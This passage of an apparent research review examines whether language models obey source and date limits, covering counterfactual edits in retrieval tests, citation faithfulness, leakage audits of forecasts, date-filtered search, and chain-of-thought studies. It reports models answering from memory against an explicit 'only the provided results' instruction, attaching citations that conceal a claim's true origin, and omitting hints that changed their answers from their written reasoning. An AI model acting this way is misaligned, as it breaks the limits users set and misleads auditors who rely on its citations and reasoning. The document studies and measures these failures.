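No instruction restricted the models to the passage, so none of this was disobedience. The same is true of some recent work. In *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), Llama-3-8B had a memorization ratio above 40% when it received passages with false answers. But the prompt contained only the passage, labeled "Background", and the question, so answering from memory broke no rule.

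### Results under an explicit source limit

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the test with ALCE's default prompts, which ask for an answer "using only the provided search results". A model that answers from memory therefore breaks a source limit.

However, the same sentence in the standard ALCE prompt also includes an instruction to answer accurately, which can conflict with following the passages once they are edited. If the passages date the first iPhone to 1967, no answer can be both accurate and faithful to them. Some answers from memory may therefore result from following the instruction to be accurate. The models also received the prompt as text to continue, with two worked examples, because they tended to ignore the citation format in a chat. They might respond differently to the same instruction from a user in conversation.

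The researchers tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama models on 800 ASQA questions, with five passages each. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages but not in the question. By default, they replaced each year with one 18 to 40 years away. They discarded the 19–24% of cases in which the new answer contained neither the original number nor the substitute. The table shows how many of the remaining answers came from memory, and how often each kind of claim had a citation.

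| Model | From memory | 95% confidence interval | Memory-based claims with a citation | Source-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
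| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, although the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

A model can also have a low rate because it has memorized few of the original numbers. When Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages, it produced the original number for 220 of the claims. With the edited passages, it repeated that number for 13.2% of these claims, compared with 2.9% of the other claims. The smallest model's rate of 1.2% may therefore result more from having memorized few numbers than from following the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 220 claims are the better test of whether it follows the edited passages, and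 it did so on 191 of them, or 87%.

All six models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Abbas and colleagues suggest that larger models would rely on memory more often, but they did not test this. Other researchers could measure how often a commercial model relies on memory, since the test only requires editing passages and reading answers.

### Plausible and implausible edits

The models also answered from memory more often when the edited date was further from the true one. When the researchers shifted dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 8.5%. When they shifted dates by 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%.

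Some edits were more extreme than you would expect from the default range, because the software treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplied all other numbers by a factor. In one example, it changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037. That answer was sensible, even though it broke the instruction to use the source.

Abbas and colleagues concede that their experiment partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest edits the closest they can get to measuring where an answer came from. The experiment cannot show how often a model relies on memory when its memory and the source agree, because both then lead to the same answer. But conflicts between the two matter most to the lawyer whose contract has unusual terms.

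Supplying between one and ten passages made no significant difference to how often Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of answers from memory, from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples teach the model to cite more, which creates more cited claims that can be wrong. That might explain a larger number of memory-based claims, but not a larger share.

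### Traces of the original fact

If an edit leaves the original fact somewhere in the source, an answer taken from the source can look like it came from memory. Abbas and colleagues at first edited only the body of each passage, not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title would be wrongly labeled as answering from memory. They discovered the problem when human reviewers disagreed with 18 of the automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason.

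In the first version of the experiment, between 31% and 95% of the supposedly memory-based answers, depending on the model and dataset, contained a value that was still visible in a title or the question. Editing the titles and excluding numbers that appeared in the question reduced the rate of memory-based answers from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 14.7% to 4.5% and from 16.2% to 2.4%, but the corrected rates reflect only four and three memory-based answers, respectively.

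Other clues to the original fact can remain even after a complete replacement. In an example from *Parameters vs. Context*, the edited passage attributes the song "Make You Feel My Love" to Tanvi Shah, but later sentences still mention "Dylan's version", so a model could infer that Bob Dylan wrote it. A model could also work out the original year of the Rio Games from a passage that places them four years after London 2012. The corrected rates may therefore still be somewhat too high.

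### Reporting the edited fact and objecting to it

Qwen2.5-14B often repeated the edited fact but also objected to it. For example, after the researchers changed the date of the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the model answered December 20, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error.

Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection if it contained both the edited and the original number and disputed the source. They found 140 objections from Qwen2.5-14B, about a quarter of its cases, compared with five from Llama-3.1-8B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and none from the smaller models. Most didn't involve a future date. The number of objections rose from 43 with the smallest edits to 193 with the largest, as expected if the model was detecting the conflict.

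In the table above, these answers count as source-based. Qwen2.5-14B's rate would rise from 13.3% to 20.0% if they were left out, and to 47% if they were counted as violations because each contains a remembered fact.

The strict count follows the wording of the prompt, since "only" rules out a remembered date. But a user who wants to know what a document contains still gets the right information, clearly separated from the model's doubts. Answering 2016 while citing a passage that gives 2029 is worse, because it hides the conflict. A prompt could avoid the ambiguity by stating whether the model should point out suspected errors.

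Human reviewers tended to be stricter than the automatic labels about what counted as using the source. Three people judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict differed from the label on 20 answers. Of these, 18 were labeled as coming from the source, but the reviewers judged that they came from memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

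### Citations chosen after the answer

Models attach citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the source, so a citation doesn't reliably show where a claim came from. Among the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of memory-based claims carried a citation.

Some of these citations may not misrepresent the claim's origin, because Abbas and colleagues counted a claim as cited if its sentence contained any citation. In one example, the question was who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, and the researchers had changed the film's year to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B named the actor Jerry Reed, gave the film's real year of 1977 in parentheses and cited three passages. Those citations may have been meant to support the actor's name, not the year.

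*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model could produce a misleading citation. A model might answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then look for a passage to cite, which the paper calls "post-rationalization". If the model finds a passage that says so, the citation is correct, even though the passage played no part in the answer. If it only matches words, it might cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the passage supports the claim and helped cause it.

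To check whether the model chose citations by matching words, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one without context to another passage, and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had previously considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

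Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure applies only to passages they had altered to attract a citation. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The passage the model originally cited was still available, so it could have taken the fact from there and added the altered passage as a second citation. The experiment shows that the model sometimes cites passages that merely contain the right words.

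### Why checking the citation doesn't reveal the origin

Researchers usually check citations with an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text supports another. ALCE scores citations this way. But if a model remembers that the Games took place in 2016 and cites an unedited passage with the same date, even a perfect checker would approve the citation, because the passage supports the claim.

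Abbas and colleagues tested whether entailment checkers could separate memory-based claims from source-based ones. They measured this by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen memory-based claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen source-based one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Four checkers averaged 0.53 across the six models.

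The researchers attribute this failure to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. This explanation fits ordinary use but not their experiment, because they had removed the original number from every passage. None of the passages Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 memory-based claims contained the claimed number, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. The checker still gave these claims a higher average support score (0.329) than the source-based ones (0.214).

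The experiment therefore shows that the checkers barely react to a wrong date in an otherwise accurate sentence. A better checker could catch such errors, but it still could not determine where the model got a claim that the cited passage supports.

### Detecting reliance on memory

Abbas and colleagues compared ten detectors, including one entailment checker, on the same claims. The two best detectors compare the model's probabilities at the token that carries the disputed fact, such as the year, with and without the passages. If the model is already confident without the passages, adding them changes little, which suggests the fact came from memory. If it becomes confident only with the passages, they probably supplied the fact.

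| What the detector measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in probabilities at the disputed token when the passages are removed (two detectors) | 0.79 for both |
| The same kind of change over a whole sentence (two detectors) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating individual passages (four detectors) | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim (entailment checker) | 0.51 |
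| Whether probabilities favor the remembered or the retrieved answer (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

Looking at a whole sentence weakens the signal because most of its tokens are unrelated to the disputed fact. Removing one passage is also a poor test, because the model can still get the same fact from another passage or from memory.

The best detectors' scores overstate how well they identify whether a model followed the source limit, because much of their success comes from distinguishing facts the model knew from facts it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B knew the original number for 220 claims but still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. Among these 220 claims, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.651.

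Measurements taken only with the passages present did no better than chance on five of the six models. Abbas and colleagues think a supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it remembers the fact, so remembered and retrieved facts look alike. They tested only output probabilities, and probes of hidden activations might still find a difference.

In practice, a detector would also have to find the suspicious fact. When it scored every number in an answer and used the highest score, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

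### Why flagging suspicious claims rarely pays

A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would produce mostly false alarms if it were used to warn users about suspicious claims, because most claims come from the source. Of 1,000 claims from Qwen2.5-7B, about 82 come from memory. A detector that catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 25% of the rest would produce 57 correct flags and 230 false ones, so only 20% of its flags would be correct.

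Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the precision, and let missing a memory-based claim be *c* times as costly as a false flag. A correct flag then saves *c*, and a false one costs 1, so the average benefit of a flag is

*qc* − (1 − *q*) = *q*(1 + *c*) − 1

This is positive only if *q* > 1/(1 + *c*). If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B, so under that assumption flagging did more harm than good on all six models.

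Penalizing a false flag as heavily as a missed claim is a demanding assumption, since a false flag only leads a user to check a sound citation. When the researchers gave a missed claim three times the penalty of a false flag, flagging reduced the total penalty by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. For an important claim, a user could instead edit the passages and ask again, which takes more computing time but tests that claim directly.

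### When the source lacks the answer

A model limited to a source should also decline to answer when the source doesn't contain the answer. Testing for this can be cleaner than substituting facts, because the source doesn't have to contain anything false that the model might reject. ALCE's prompts include a warning that some search results may be irrelevant, but no instructions for what to do if none of them helps.

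*aiXamine* (2025) describes a testing platform that uses FaithEval, a benchmark of 4,992 questions with accompanying texts, to test whether models stick to the text they are given. Some texts lack the answer, and the model should reply "unknown" or similar. Others contradict each other, and the model should report the conflict. A third group contains false claims that the model should follow, as in counterfactual substitution.

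As with recall tests, a good score means little unless the model already knew the answer. To check this, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, first ask each question ten times without a document. They treat the answer as known if the model is right at least seven times and as unknown if it is never right. They then supply a document that either contains an answer or doesn't.

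When the document was unhelpful, Llama-3-70B declined to answer 43.3% of the questions for which it knew the answer. Kim and colleagues count this as an error because their prompt told the model to decline only if both the document was unhelpful and the model didn't know the answer. If the prompt had limited the model to the document, declining would have been correct. The result shows that an unhelpful document can stop a model from using what it knows, but not how often this would happen if the prompt forbade outside knowledge.

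Combining the two designs would give a better test of obedience. Researchers could select questions that a model reliably answers from memory, supply documents that lack the answers, and forbid any other source. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a violation, as long as the document offered no clues. Wrong answers would need closer reading, because a model can answer wrongly while using only its source. When the documents were unhelpful, Llama-3-70B's wrong answers most often came from irrelevant details in the text.

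## Auditing written reasoning and search results

Researchers can also read what a model wrote to check whether it followed a limit. They need only one answer and a way to date the facts in it, without a second prompt or an edited document. If the model used a search tool, they can also read the pages it found. Both checks can find forbidden information only if it appears in writing.

### Dating and weighing each claim

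Li and colleagues audited models' reasoning by judging each answer as a whole. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) instead examines each claim separately and estimates how much it contributed to the forecast.

One audit method has the forecasting model list the facts it relies on before it gives a forecast. A language model then sorts these claims by type. Definitions and stable facts count as safe without a date check, while claims that reveal the outcome or its consequences always count as leaked. Any other claim counts as leaked if the earliest date on which the public could have known it falls after the date limit. The forecasting model gives this date, a language model judges whether it is plausible, and a web search supplies a better one if it isn't.

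This outside check matters because models can misdate what they know. In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to predict, using only information available by September 1, 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. It listed three claims about his settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and dated them to late August, but the settlement came on September 29. The check can also miss violations. In the same example, the software classed three earlier events, including Musk's tweet, as timeless definitions, which exempted them from the date check. Those events did precede the limit, but a later event misclassified in the same way could escape the audit.

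A leaked claim may decide the forecast or make no difference to it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the claims, and the earnings are the change in the forecast. The researchers rerun the model with different subsets of the claims, then average how much each claim adds over every order in which the claims could arrive. For *n* claims, the Shapley value of claim *i* is

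*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out claim *i*, |*S*| is the number of claims in the subset, and *v*(*S*) is how far the model's prediction score rises above a baseline when it sees only those claims. The leaked share of the decision weight is then

Σ |*φᵢ*| *ℓᵢ* / Σ |*φᵢ*|

where *ℓᵢ* is 1 if claim *i* leaked and 0 if it didn't.

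Suppose a model must forecast, as of the end of March, whether a central bank will cut its interest rate by June. With no claims in front of it, the model gives a probability of 50%. Its answer lists three claims:

- A: inflation has fallen for three months (known in March)
- B: the bank's governor favors a cut (known in March)
- C: the bank cut its rate in May (leaked)

Claim A alone raises the forecast to 56%, B alone to 62%, and the two together to 68%. Any set that includes C gives 92%, because C reveals the outcome and the other claims then add nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each claim adds in each order.

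| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 6 | 33 |

Only one of the three claims, C, leaked, but it accounts for 33/42, or 79%, of the decision weight. If C had left the forecast unchanged, its share would have been zero.

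A set of three claims has eight subsets, but a set of twenty has more than a million. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a sample of at most 1,200 subsets when an answer has more than eight claims.

### Results without a search tool

Zhang and colleagues audited three models on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,942 came from Autocast, an older collection of forecasting-tournament questions, and resolved before all three training cutoffs. The other 827 came from ForecastBench and resolved after the cutoffs, so no model could have memorized their outcomes. The prompt set a date limit, and the models could not search the web. The table shows the average leaked share.

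| Model | Outcome possibly memorized | Outcome not in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small shares in the last column to claims that the models invented and dated after the limit. The audit therefore raises few false alarms when the model has no search tool. The shares in the middle column are five to nine times as high, which is good evidence that the audit detects recalled facts, although the two groups contain different questions.

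The averages hide large differences between answers. In the Musk example, the leaked claims carried 46% of the decision weight.

### What the audit leaves out

Forbidden knowledge may have influenced Claude's forecasts more than the average of 1% suggests, because the audit scores only what the model writes down, and the prompt includes an instruction to leave out anything from after the limit. A model that has memorized an outcome can list three harmless facts and adjust its probability to fit the outcome. Li and colleagues suspected that this had happened in the clean reasoning in their own audit.

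The Shapley values can also miss what the model remembers, because they divide up only the difference between the forecast with all the claims and the forecast with none. Every rerun uses the same model weights, and the prompts that Zhang and colleagues publish for the reruns set no date limit. If the model remembers that the central bank cut its rate, it might answer 90% before it sees any claims. The audit would then use 90% as the baseline and give the remembered outcome no weight.

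They also tested a variant called Self-Correction, in which a language model flagged the leaked claims and the forecasting model answered again without them. On the questions from before the cutoffs, the leaked shares fell to 1.6%, 1.7% and 0.8%, but accuracy, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points for any model. The audit cannot show whether the leaked claims had contributed little to accuracy or the models kept using what they remembered without writing it down.

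### Does written reasoning disclose what drove the answer?

Nobody can easily measure how often a memorized outcome influences a forecast without appearing in the reasoning, so researchers have studied a simpler case. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, check whether the model switches to the hinted answer, and then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

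Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates also depended heavily on the judging method. For these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and decided whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which combined keyword matching with a panel of three other models, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. The experiments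 show that models often fail to disclose an influence, but they don't provide a miss rate that auditors could apply to forecasts.

Acknowledgment also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A remembered outcome differs from both because it never appears in the prompt, and the model may not be able to identify it as the source of its answer. A date limit also gives the model a reason not to mention what it remembers.

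An auditor also needs access to the "thinking" text that reasoning models produce before a separate answer. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both texts for keywords related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had such keywords only in the thinking text, and 11.8% had none in either. The claim-level audit uses the list of facts in the answer, so it would miss a forbidden fact that appeared only in the thinking text.

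Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission does not always mean the reasoning is false. A short explanation cannot list everything that affected an answer, but it may still describe part of what the model did. To test this on three small models, they removed reasoning that didn't mention an influential hint and put an ellipsis in its place. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had affected those answers. They also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer by changing which arguments the model writes in its reasoning.

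This is a fair defense of written reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for forbidden facts. If a remembered outcome affects which legitimate arguments the model selects, the reasoning does lead to the forecast but shows no sign of the remembered outcome.

Zaman and Srivastava's sampling experiment is more useful for audits. They generated many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's supposed opinion, the chance for a group of 16 answers that had followed it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra answers made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. An auditor could request many forecasts and check each for a forbidden fact, but finding none would still be weak evidence that the model hadn't used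 one.

### When models rely on their reasoning

Recent evidence suggests that written reasoning may matter least when a model has already memorized the answer. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. After a model answered, they replaced one word of its written reasoning with an antonym and measured whether the probability of that answer fell. On questions that test knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, it fell for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less training text. On mathematics and logic questions, the overall effect of the change was not larger in languages with less training text.

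Resck and colleagues conclude that models rely on their reasoning more often when they cannot recall the answer. If this also holds for forecasts, the reasoning would be least informative about outcomes the model has memorized.

Caution is warranted because the models have only 4 to 8 billion weights and produced valid reasoning and answers for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. Also, within a single language, a model's less confident answers did not depend more on its reasoning. The pattern therefore concerns differences between languages and doesn't establish that remembering a particular outcome makes the reasoning irrelevant.

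*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a test based on a similar idea, in which the researchers cut a model's reasoning short and forced it to answer. The more reasoning they removed, the larger the accuracy gap became between questions from the training data and new ones. They argue that reasoning hides how much a model has memorized, because the model can also work out answers to the new questions. The same test may not expose leakage under a date limit, since Li and colleagues found that, with such a limit, the gaps were similar for immediate answers and step-by-step reasoning.

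### Forbidden information in search results

A model with a search tool can break a date limit by reading the outcome on a web page, even if it doesn't remember that outcome. Researchers usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to exclude pages published after a chosen day.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They set each filter to the day the question opened, ran 10 to 20 searches per question and collected about 100 pages from each search engine. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read every page and rated any information from after that day on a scale from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (directly reveals the answer). DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

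| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the filter date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 (strong evidence or the answer) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are reasonably reliable. The model's rating matched the human rating on 76% of the 134 pages that people also rated, counting 0 and 1 as equal, and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings. But the last two rows describe the worst of about 100 pages per question, so a forecasting system that reads only five pages will often miss the one that reveals the answer.

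El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by giving different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, whose training ended before the questions opened. They used 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Without any pages, the model's Brier score was 0.244. With an average of 74 clean pages per question, it was 0.242, hardly better than always answering 50%. With only the pages rated 3 or 4, fewer than five per question, it fell to 0.108. A few leaked pages can therefore help a lot, but the experiment doesn't measure how much leakage inflates a typical backtest, because the researchers selected questions that had an answer to find. The model also rated the pages itself, so it may have misread some of them in the same way when rating and when forecasting.

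The claim-level audit found the same problem with another search service, Perplexity. When Zhang and colleagues gave their three models date-filtered search results, the leaked share on the 827 questions from after the training cutoffs rose from below 1% to between 16.7% and 18.5%. The models could not have memorized those outcomes, so nearly all of the increase must come from the search results or from errors in dating the claims. On the older questions, the leaked share was lower, at 4.7% to 13.1%. This is surprising because older pages have had more time to change, and El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about 46% of Google's pages for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. The two studies used different questions and search services, so the discrepancy may have nothing to do with the age of the questions.

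### Why date filters fail

Websites often edit a page without changing its publication date. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. The page around an unedited article can also change. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to a report of a launch in December 2023.

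Some pages give the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A researcher who checked the printed dates as a backup to the search engine's filter would have kept this page.

A page can also suggest that an event did not happen by not mentioning it. For example, a model answering a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024 could find a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. El Lahib and colleagues never rated such pages above 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement.

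A search engine's ranking can leak later information even if every page it returns is old and unedited, because the engine uses current software and information to decide which old pages are relevant. An audit that dates each claim in those pages would miss this. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter that allowed only pages from before 2020. Among the top results was an article about the Electoral College, although few people would have linked that date with American politics before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. They can only infer that later events influenced the ranking, since they cannot see what the search engine would have returned at the time.

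### Frozen collections and retrieval logs

Some researchers keep live web search and add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four safeguards: the search engine's date filter, a language model that screens the results for leaks, date restrictions on the system's other tools, and a block on web pages that announce how a question resolved. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) places a leak filter between the web and the model. These systems can draw on the whole web, but their screening models can miss leaks.

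Removing pages can also distort the test by making forecasting easier than it was at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have contained misleading information before someone updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read that earlier version, but the filter removes the updated page altogether.

The alternative is to search a fixed collection of stored pages. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses about 18.8 million news articles that a web crawler saved between March 2025 and May 2026. Later edits cannot affect these copies, and other researchers can repeat a search and get the same results. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such collections but did not test whether the collections leak less.

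A frozen collection still depends on correct dates. *Forecast-Dojo* takes an article's date from the page's publication or modification data, or from the crawl time if there is none. If a website published an article on Monday and added the outcome on Wednesday without changing the date, and the crawler saved the page on Thursday, a model forecasting from Tuesday could read the outcome. Using the crawl time for every article would prevent this, because the saved text must have existed by then, but it would hide some articles that were already available on the forecast date.

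Even when a search tool returns only stored pages, its ranking can reflect present-day knowledge. El Lahib and colleagues describe a benchmark by the company FutureSearch that returns only stored pages but ranks them with live Google search, so present-day knowledge still affects which pages the model sees. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or an older embedding model (a model that represents texts as numbers to compare their meaning). *Forecast-Dojo* uses an embedding model from 2025, so knowledge of events in 2026 cannot affect how it ranks articles for forecasts made that year.

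*AlphaBet* (2026), a forecasting system built on a similar collection, adds a check on what the model reads. Its search tool returns only articles dated no later than the forecast date. To open an article, the model must give an identifier that its searches returned at the current step of the forecast, and the software checks the date again. Checking the identifier requires a record of what each search returned.

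Such a retrieval log is better evidence than the model's own account of its sources, because ordinary software writes it. If an answer contains a forbidden fact that appears in neither the prompt nor any retrieved text, the model must have recalled or guessed it. If a retrieved page contains the fact, the log shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the page influenced the answer, since a page can support a claim without being its source. A log is complete only if every search goes through the researchers' own tools, so the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* leaves the built-in search of Gemini and Anthropic models off.

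### Removing leaked claims during the forecast

Zhang and colleagues also use their claim checks to prevent leakage, in a system they call TimeSPEC. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with a list of claims. A supervisor, also a language model, then checks the date of each claim and searches the web when a date is uncertain. If the supervisor finds a leak, the model runs new searches and writes a second draft, which the supervisor also checks. Finally, the model makes a forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

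The table compares TimeSPEC with filtered search alone on the 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models may have memorized. Accuracy is again 1 minus the Brier score, in percent.

| Model | Leaked share, search alone | Leaked share, TimeSPEC | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search alone | Accuracy, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 80.5 | 85.4 | 83.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
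| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 83.9 | 84.2 | 83.9 |

On the 827 later questions, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share from 16.7–18.5% to 2.7–4.2%. Accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower than with search alone, and Qwen kept most of its gain from searching. Claude was no more accurate with TimeSPEC than with a date limit and no search. TimeSPEC also takes more computing, since one question can require two drafts, two rounds of checks and a final forecast.

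The low leaked shares partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues measured them. The supervisor and the audit use the same instructions to judge claims, so they can easily miss the same leaks.

The final step also depends on the model following an instruction to use only the approved claims, and models sometimes break such source limits. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless write that no unchecked knowledge can influence the final answer, because the prompt contains only the question and those claims. They are more accurate in their list of limitations, where they concede that the system blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

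They also tried TimeSPEC with Qwen on three harder tasks: ranking five companies in the same industry by stock performance over the six months from December 1, 2019, which included the start of the pandemic; estimating the salaries in new basketball contracts; and predicting US Supreme Court rulings. Each task has its own score, where 1 is perfect, and a random stock ranking would average 0.5. The leaked share is in parentheses.

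| Task | Date limit, no search | Search alone | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share rankings | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Basketball salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Zhang and colleagues use the loss in score to measure how much of the original performance came from leaks. It is hard to know whether TimeSPEC's stock rankings are, as they say, what an honest analyst could have produced before the pandemic. In one published example, TimeSPEC ranked Moderna first among five healthcare companies, which proved correct because of its Covid-19 vaccine. The answer cited the company's strong recovery in 2019, and the audit put the leaked share at 0%. An analyst could have made that argument in December 2019, but a model that had learned about the vaccine in training could also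 have chosen it to justify the ranking.

A loss in score can also come from an ordinary mistake. The basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a contract worth $41.06 million a year on June 30, 2019, a week after the date limit for that question. Given the date limit but no search, Qwen answered $41.0 million and listed the contract itself among its facts. TimeSPEC removed the contract and estimated $29.5 million, which Zhang and colleagues call an honest error. But Qwen's first answer had also cited the league's maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience, about $39.9 million, which was public knowledge before the limit. Using that figure alone would have given an estimate within 3% of the right answer.

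## Token probabilities and internal activations

Researchers can look for remembered outcomes that never appear in a model's text by examining values such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens and its *activations*, the intermediate values that it computes on the way to those probabilities. For cited claims, Abbas and colleagues' best detectors used token probabilities. Researchers can use such values to show that a model holds forbidden information, but it is harder to show that the information affected an answer.

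### How strongly a model recalls an outcome

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely a model is to have memorized the outcome behind each forecast. They call this estimate *Lookahead Propensity* (LAP) and check whether the model's forecasts are better where it is high. They have changed the definition of LAP since the paper's first version in December 2025.

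The original LAP measures how familiar the forecasting prompt is. The model reads a text, such as a news headline, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. Common words get high probabilities in any text, so the researchers keep only the 20% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and take their geometric mean:

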